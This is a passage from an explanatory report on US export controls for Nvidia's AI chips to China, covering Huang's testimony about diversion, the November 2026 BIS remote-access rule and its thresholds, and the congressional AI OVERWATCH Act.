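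In his prepared statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had complied with export law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

Later that day, according to Gregory Meeks, Huang agreed that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", which he had previously denied. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news", according to AFP's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026). Tangermann, citing Bloomberg, reports more cautiously that Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

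Tangermann's article goes too far when it says Huang admitted that his company had smuggled chips. A manufacturer can accept that smuggling happens without having taken part or known about a particular shipment. The main claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed and stopped in June 2025 | Nvidia and the US government agree |
| Some Nvidia chips have reached China through diversion | Huang acknowledged it under oath, according to members of both parties |
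| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | An allegation under investigation, which Huang disputes |
| Nvidia knowingly sold chips for diversion | Huang denies it, and his reported acknowledgement does not establish it |

Huang's denial about Megaspeed is weaker than it sounds, because he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold the company or what checks Nvidia had made, and he did not recall or know why the sales had stopped. A customer worth billions of dollars would normally get a chief executive's attention, especially when he knew one of its executives personally.

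Nvidia's best defence is that the government never formally told it to stop. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia told the Financial Times it had received no such letter about Megaspeed and had blocked the company voluntarily, Gioino reported. But the Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's sales records the month before, which was a fairly clear warning. This defence is stronger for earlier sales, some of which may have happened after the department began its investigation.

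Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not restricting sales to Megaspeed sooner. Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, officials left a suspected diversion route open for diplomatic reasons, much as they had reportedly delayed additions to the Entity List.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released new restrictions on remote access four days after Huang resigned. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Regulators do not normally say that others wrote their rules, and Bessent was publicly criticising Lutnick, so the wording seemed to reflect the White House's low confidence in the Commerce Department on this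 subject.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case.

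The requirement also covers a data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Otherwise an operator could buy Blackwells for European customers and rent them to Alibaba a month later. Operators and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Failing to ask doesn't protect them, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

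A "significant" volume means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide 757 of them before it needs a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

For the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the number is 333. Either group of chips could do about 2.3 trillion trillion operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. At that rate, training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would take a little over four months, and training one on the scale of GPT-4 would take more than two years. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power for research and for running finished models but restricts the largest training runs.

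A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of ten data centers. This would not help if one operator ran all ten on networks that let them share work as a single system, because BIS counts such "linked" data centers together. Separate operators might each stay below the limit, and the customer could use their chips for inference or small experiments, but combining them for one large training run would be much harder.

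The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but it would be difficult to enforce. The chips that rank videos can often train a language model too, so an inspector would need to know what software they were running.

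The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it also does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that have never left the United States. American officials can investigate a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, though.

### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal. A buyer there needs one even if it has no Chinese owner or customers. The requirement lets BIS examine a company like Megaspeed before its chips ship, although BIS could still approve a buyer that lied.

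Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence, but would still need one to rent a significant volume of those chips to a Chinese company.

Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws and that it was discussing the details with US authorities, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). BIS gave no specific reason for including Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The article said the most likely reason was a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to use a large data center. If TikTok used the chips there only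 to recommend videos, the remote-access requirement might not apply, but the supplier would still need a licence to send them to Brazil.

The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. If the secretary lacked that power, smugglers could move to a sixth country. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

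### When each part applies

Some news reports said the rule took effect immediately on 16 November. Its text says that it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was on 19 November, and it gives some companies more time:

| Part of the rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new supplies to data centers with significant Chinese use | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for the five added countries | 19 November 2026 |
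| Shipments already on their way | 30 days' grace if they meet certain conditions |
| Data centers already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Formal repeal of the AI Diffusion rule | 19 November 2026 |
| Public comments | Until 19 January 2027 |

The February deadline may settle what happens to some of the chips that angered Huizenga. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia that runs Blackwells for its parent appears to be providing computing power to a company headquartered in China, so it would then need a licence to continue, despite the permission in the May guidance. Under the rule, operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needed new chips but might matter little to one that already had enough.

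BIS may also face a dispute over whether earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster called the agency's statements on this in the rule "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to contest any claim that they needed a licence before November.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in China and certain other places to have advanced chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that such a chip is a restricted data-center product, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. This affects the supply of competing chips more than access to Nvidia's.

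### Licensed H200 sales after the rule

The rule did not cancel the H200 licences BIS had already granted or end the case-by-case policy for selling the chips to buyers in China. The technical ceilings, the limit tied to American sales and the 25 percent tariff also stayed in place. Nvidia had stopped shipping by 17 November, but the rule did not require it to.

The treatment of an H200 now depends on where it is and who owns it:

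| What a Chinese company wants to do | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s from the United States for use in China | Case by case, under the January conditions |
| Buy H200s through a subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 757 H200s in Malaysia | Case by case, unless an exemption applies |
| Rent a smaller number in Malaysia | No remote-access licence needed |

A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get permission to rent a large number of H200s in Malaysia than to own them there. That makes some sense, because an independent operator can cut off a customer that breaks the conditions. It is harder to explain why BIS is more willing to license H200s for China itself, since US officials can inspect a Malaysian data center more easily than a Chinese one.

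If BIS refuses many of the remote-access licences, Chinese companies will have more reason to want H200s in China. Beijing's import restrictions would then hurt them more, and the pressure to release the chips waiting in Hong Kong could increase.

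## How Congress oversees the sales

Congress has a legal right to see H200 licence applications, but it does not vote on them. Members would have to pass a law to stop a sale that BIS wants to approve. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would give members advance notice of each sale.

### Who may see a licence application

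Exporters tell BIS who their customers are and how much those customers want to buy, information that competitors would like to have. The Export Control Reform Act therefore keeps applications, licences and BIS's decisions secret and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The commerce secretary can release them after deciding that disclosure is in the national interest.

Under the U.S. Code, BIS must give licence information, even if it is confidential, to the chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls who asks for it. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, therefore has the same right to the records as Brian Mast, the Republican chairman. Neither may publish confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest".

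At the July hearing, members who had read the confidential list of H200 applications that Kessler mentioned could question him about it but could not tell the public what it contained. BIS had compiled its summary of approvals two months earlier. If that was the list Kessler meant, then when he called the shipments "trivial", some of his questioners already knew that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips.

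In May, Senator Chris Coons wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for "clearer answers" about H200 licences and shipments, Bloomberg Law reported. Only the leaders of the responsible committees have a guaranteed right to licence records, and Coons does not lead the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Lutnick could still have answered him in public by deciding that disclosure was in the national interest.

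The president must also tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees about proposed changes to the export regulations and explain why they are needed. That gives them warning of a change like the January rule, but no power to reject it. Opponents can't easily challenge such a change in court, because the act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that normally lets judges review agency decisions.

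### The release on 19 November

Mast said in his announcement that he had "exercised his authorities" to publish the licence records. The decision belonged to the full House Foreign Affairs Committee, though, and Inquisitr reported that its members voted for publication that day. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 act.

The release disclosed the approval total and several buyers' names, which Kessler had withheld in July. But the records stopped at 11 May, before any chips had shipped, and left out the information on denials that BIS said Congress had received. That information would have made it easier to judge Mast's complaint that BIS had been careless. A committee can choose which records to publish, and Mast was trying to pass his own bill on chip exports at the time.

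Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, defended the process, saying it had taken more than half a year and produced approvals with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Meeks sided with Mast on this point and said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

Mast introduced the bill on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described it as oversight like that used for arms sales. Congress has reviewed major arms sales under a similar procedure since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

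As originally written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 or memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, as well as some slower chips. The H200 exceeds both thresholds, and the H20 exceeds the bandwidth threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt, so the bill might not cover the RTX Pro 5500, a professional graphics chip that Chinese companies ordered by the million.

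The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The bill also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of these countries, wherever they take delivery. Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the review by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

A sale would go through these steps:

1. BIS and the other departments that review licences prepare to approve an application.
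2. At least 30 days before approval, BIS sends it to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the number of chips, the buyer and the licence conditions.
3. BIS certifies that the sale will not help the buyer's country militarily, reduce the supply of chips to Americans or weaken the US lead in computing power. It attaches the analysis behind each certification.
4. Congress has 30 days to pass a joint resolution prohibiting the sale. Special procedures speed up the votes, although in the House they apply only after a committee has sent the resolution to the floor.
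5. The president signs or vetoes the resolution. If it has not become law when the 30 days end, BIS may issue the licence.

If Congress passed a resolution to block a sale, the president could veto it, and the sale would usually go ahead because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

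The deadline would make an override even harder. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a resolution. If Congress passed one on day 20, the president could wait until day 31 to veto it, by which time BIS could already have issued the licence.

The certifications could therefore block more sales than the votes would. BIS would have to certify that there was enough high-bandwidth memory to meet all American demand, when the largest manufacturer had sold its entire output for 2026. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the US advantage over China in installed computing power. Taken literally, this condition rules out every H200 sale to China, since each chip adds to China's total. Officials who wanted to approve a sale would have to argue that the effect was too small to matter.

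The original bill would also cancel existing licences and ban new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. It set no deadline for the strategy, so a slow administration could prolong the ban. The strategy would have to include an intelligence assessment of whether China would scale back its own chip industry if it could buy American chips. That assessment would test David Sacks's main argument for selling the H200.

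### From committee to the defence bill

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Mast introduces the bill in the House |
| January 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it, 42–2 |
| 30 April 2026 | A senator introduces a Senate version |
| June 2026 | Mast offers a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill |
| July 2026 | The Senate Armed Services Committee includes the act in its defence bill, which it approves 18–9 |
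| By 15 October 2026 | The full House has passed its own defence bill |
| 3 December 2026 | Tim Scott agrees to include the act in the final defence bill |

Both vote counts come from *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill* (Nair, 2026). The 42–2 vote shows strong support from both parties on the House committee. The 18–9 vote is much weaker evidence of support for the chip provisions, because senators were voting on a $1.2 trillion defence package. The Senate version had two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026*.

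WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, a Republican senator, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate committee's defence bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. Leaders then had to negotiate a single text.

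Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip bills needed, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called his endorsement his first show of support for the bills.

On 4 December the act was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill and Trump had to sign it. The act has a better chance as part of the defence bill, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Trump could veto the whole package, but Congress overrode him after he did that in 2020.

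The sponsors also changed the act. The June amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), renamed the required strategy the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a title more likely to appeal to the White House. The act as it stood in December would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, Faisal reported.

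The H200 would presumably be in the group that Congress could review. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so it was unclear whether they had kept the certifications or the cancellation of existing licences. If they dropped the cancellation, Nvidia could resume H200 shipments under licences it already holds, without review by Congress.

### Tracking, remote access and equipment

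Three related proposals were also due to go into the defence bill:

| Proposal | What it would do | Earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | In the Senate committee's defence bill |
| Remote-access provisions | Restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers | The House passed a separate bill by Michael Lawler |
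| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their controls | In the Senate committee's defence bill |

Bill Huizenga, who questioned Kessler about smuggled Blackwells in July, proposed a version of the tracking requirement for the House defence bill. The proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would first require the Commerce Department to assess which methods could reliably verify a chip's location. Tracking could show that an H200 had left the buyer's data center, but not that a military laboratory was using it over a network. Beijing already suspected Nvidia's chips of containing tracking devices, and the requirement could give it another reason to refuse them.

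Although no law obliged it to, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

The remote-access provisions overlap with the rule BIS issued in November. Their main advantage is that they would be harder to repeal, since a later administration could repeal the BIS rule without Congress.

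The MATCH Act concerns the factories that make competing chips, not sales of Nvidia's chips. It would affect the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, whose machines Chinese chipmakers want. Negotiators softened it to let both companies service restricted machines in China with US permission.

Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, has proposed restoring a presumption of denial for sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). If that covered the H200, it would reverse the January policy. McCaul argued for his bill in committee in April, but it was not among those Scott agreed to add to the defence bill.

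### Objections to the act

David Sacks said the AI OVERWATCH Act would "take away President Trump's authorities" and handicap his strategy, Nair reported. The act would limit the president's discretion, as Sacks says. BIS would have to wait at least 30 days and justify the sale to Congress, so Trump could no longer offer Beijing a quick licence during trade talks.

The votes would take away less power than Sacks suggested, since Trump could veto any resolution. The certifications and the temporary ban would take away more. Mast replied that companies like Nvidia wanted to sell millions of advanced chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*.

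Supporters also argue that the procedure is familiar and that the bill would write some of BIS's own H200 conditions into law. This reasonably answers the charge of interference, although the original certifications are much stricter than the January rule. The comparison with arms sales is imperfect because the US government closely supervises many arms sales and can withhold spare parts later, while a data center can run for years without further help from Nvidia. This arguably makes review before delivery more important for chips than for fighter jets.

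Jensen Huang argued that the act would make American companies less competitive. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the provisions, warned against letting corporate profits override national security. Huang's argument was much weaker by December, because the government already kept Blackwell data-center chips out of China and Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s there.

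Huang seems to have changed his mind as well. At a televised Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his legislation and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" In 2025 Nvidia helped keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. Supporting the new act might help Nvidia repair its reputation in Congress without giving up much in the short term.

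### The December interviews

Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, agreed to be interviewed without a subpoena. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced separate "transcribed interviews" with that committee, the select committee on China and the Intelligence Committee. In these interviews, members and their staff can question a witness in private while a stenographer records the answers. Gioino reported that Huang's interview on 1 December lasted 11 hours. Teter's followed the next day.

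A long private interview allows more detailed questions than a public hearing, where each member gets a few minutes. But the public learned about these interviews mainly from statements by politicians, who emphasise the answers that help their side.

The committees wanted to know who at Nvidia was responsible for checking customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Huang repeatedly named Teter as the person in charge of export compliance, customer checks and dealings with the government. Meeks said Teter described compliance as the job of "a group of people" (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027*, 2026). Both accounts could be true in a large company, but they left the committees without a clear answer.

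Huang also said he was not aware that China's military used Nvidia chips and that he would defer to the government on national security. BIS relies on Nvidia to certify that the chips are not for military users, so the company and the government may each be counting on the other to check.

Meeks said Teter did not know of any checks on H200s after they had shipped to China. BIS might have inspected buyers without telling him, but his answer makes Kessler's July assurance about inspections and audits harder to accept without evidence.

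Several basic facts were still missing from the public record on 4 December:

| Information | What Congress had | What the public had |
|---|---|---|
| H200 applications refused | Information on denials, according to BIS | No count |
| Licences granted after 11 May | Unclear, since Kessler's list may have ended in May | A few buyers named in the press |
| Chips shipped under each licence | Unclear | Nvidia's revenue and press reports |
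| Checks on chips in China | Teter's answer that he knew of none | Meeks's account of that answer |
| BIS's warnings to exporters about particular customers | Scott had requested a list | No list |

Scott asked for every "is informed" letter that BIS had sent since 1 January 2025. The letters would help test Nvidia's statement that it had received none about Megaspeed.

After Huang's interview, Meeks also said Congress must learn why administration officials "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications". Lutnick had agreed to testify to Scott's committee, and according to a headline from Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, senators had voted to subpoena him if he missed a hearing on 17 December.

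Meeks expects Huang and Teter to face more questions in 2027, after the Congress elected in November's midterms takes office. Nobody has set dates or decided what the interviews would cover. Meeks can already request the missing licence records, but he will need the full committee's agreement to publish them.
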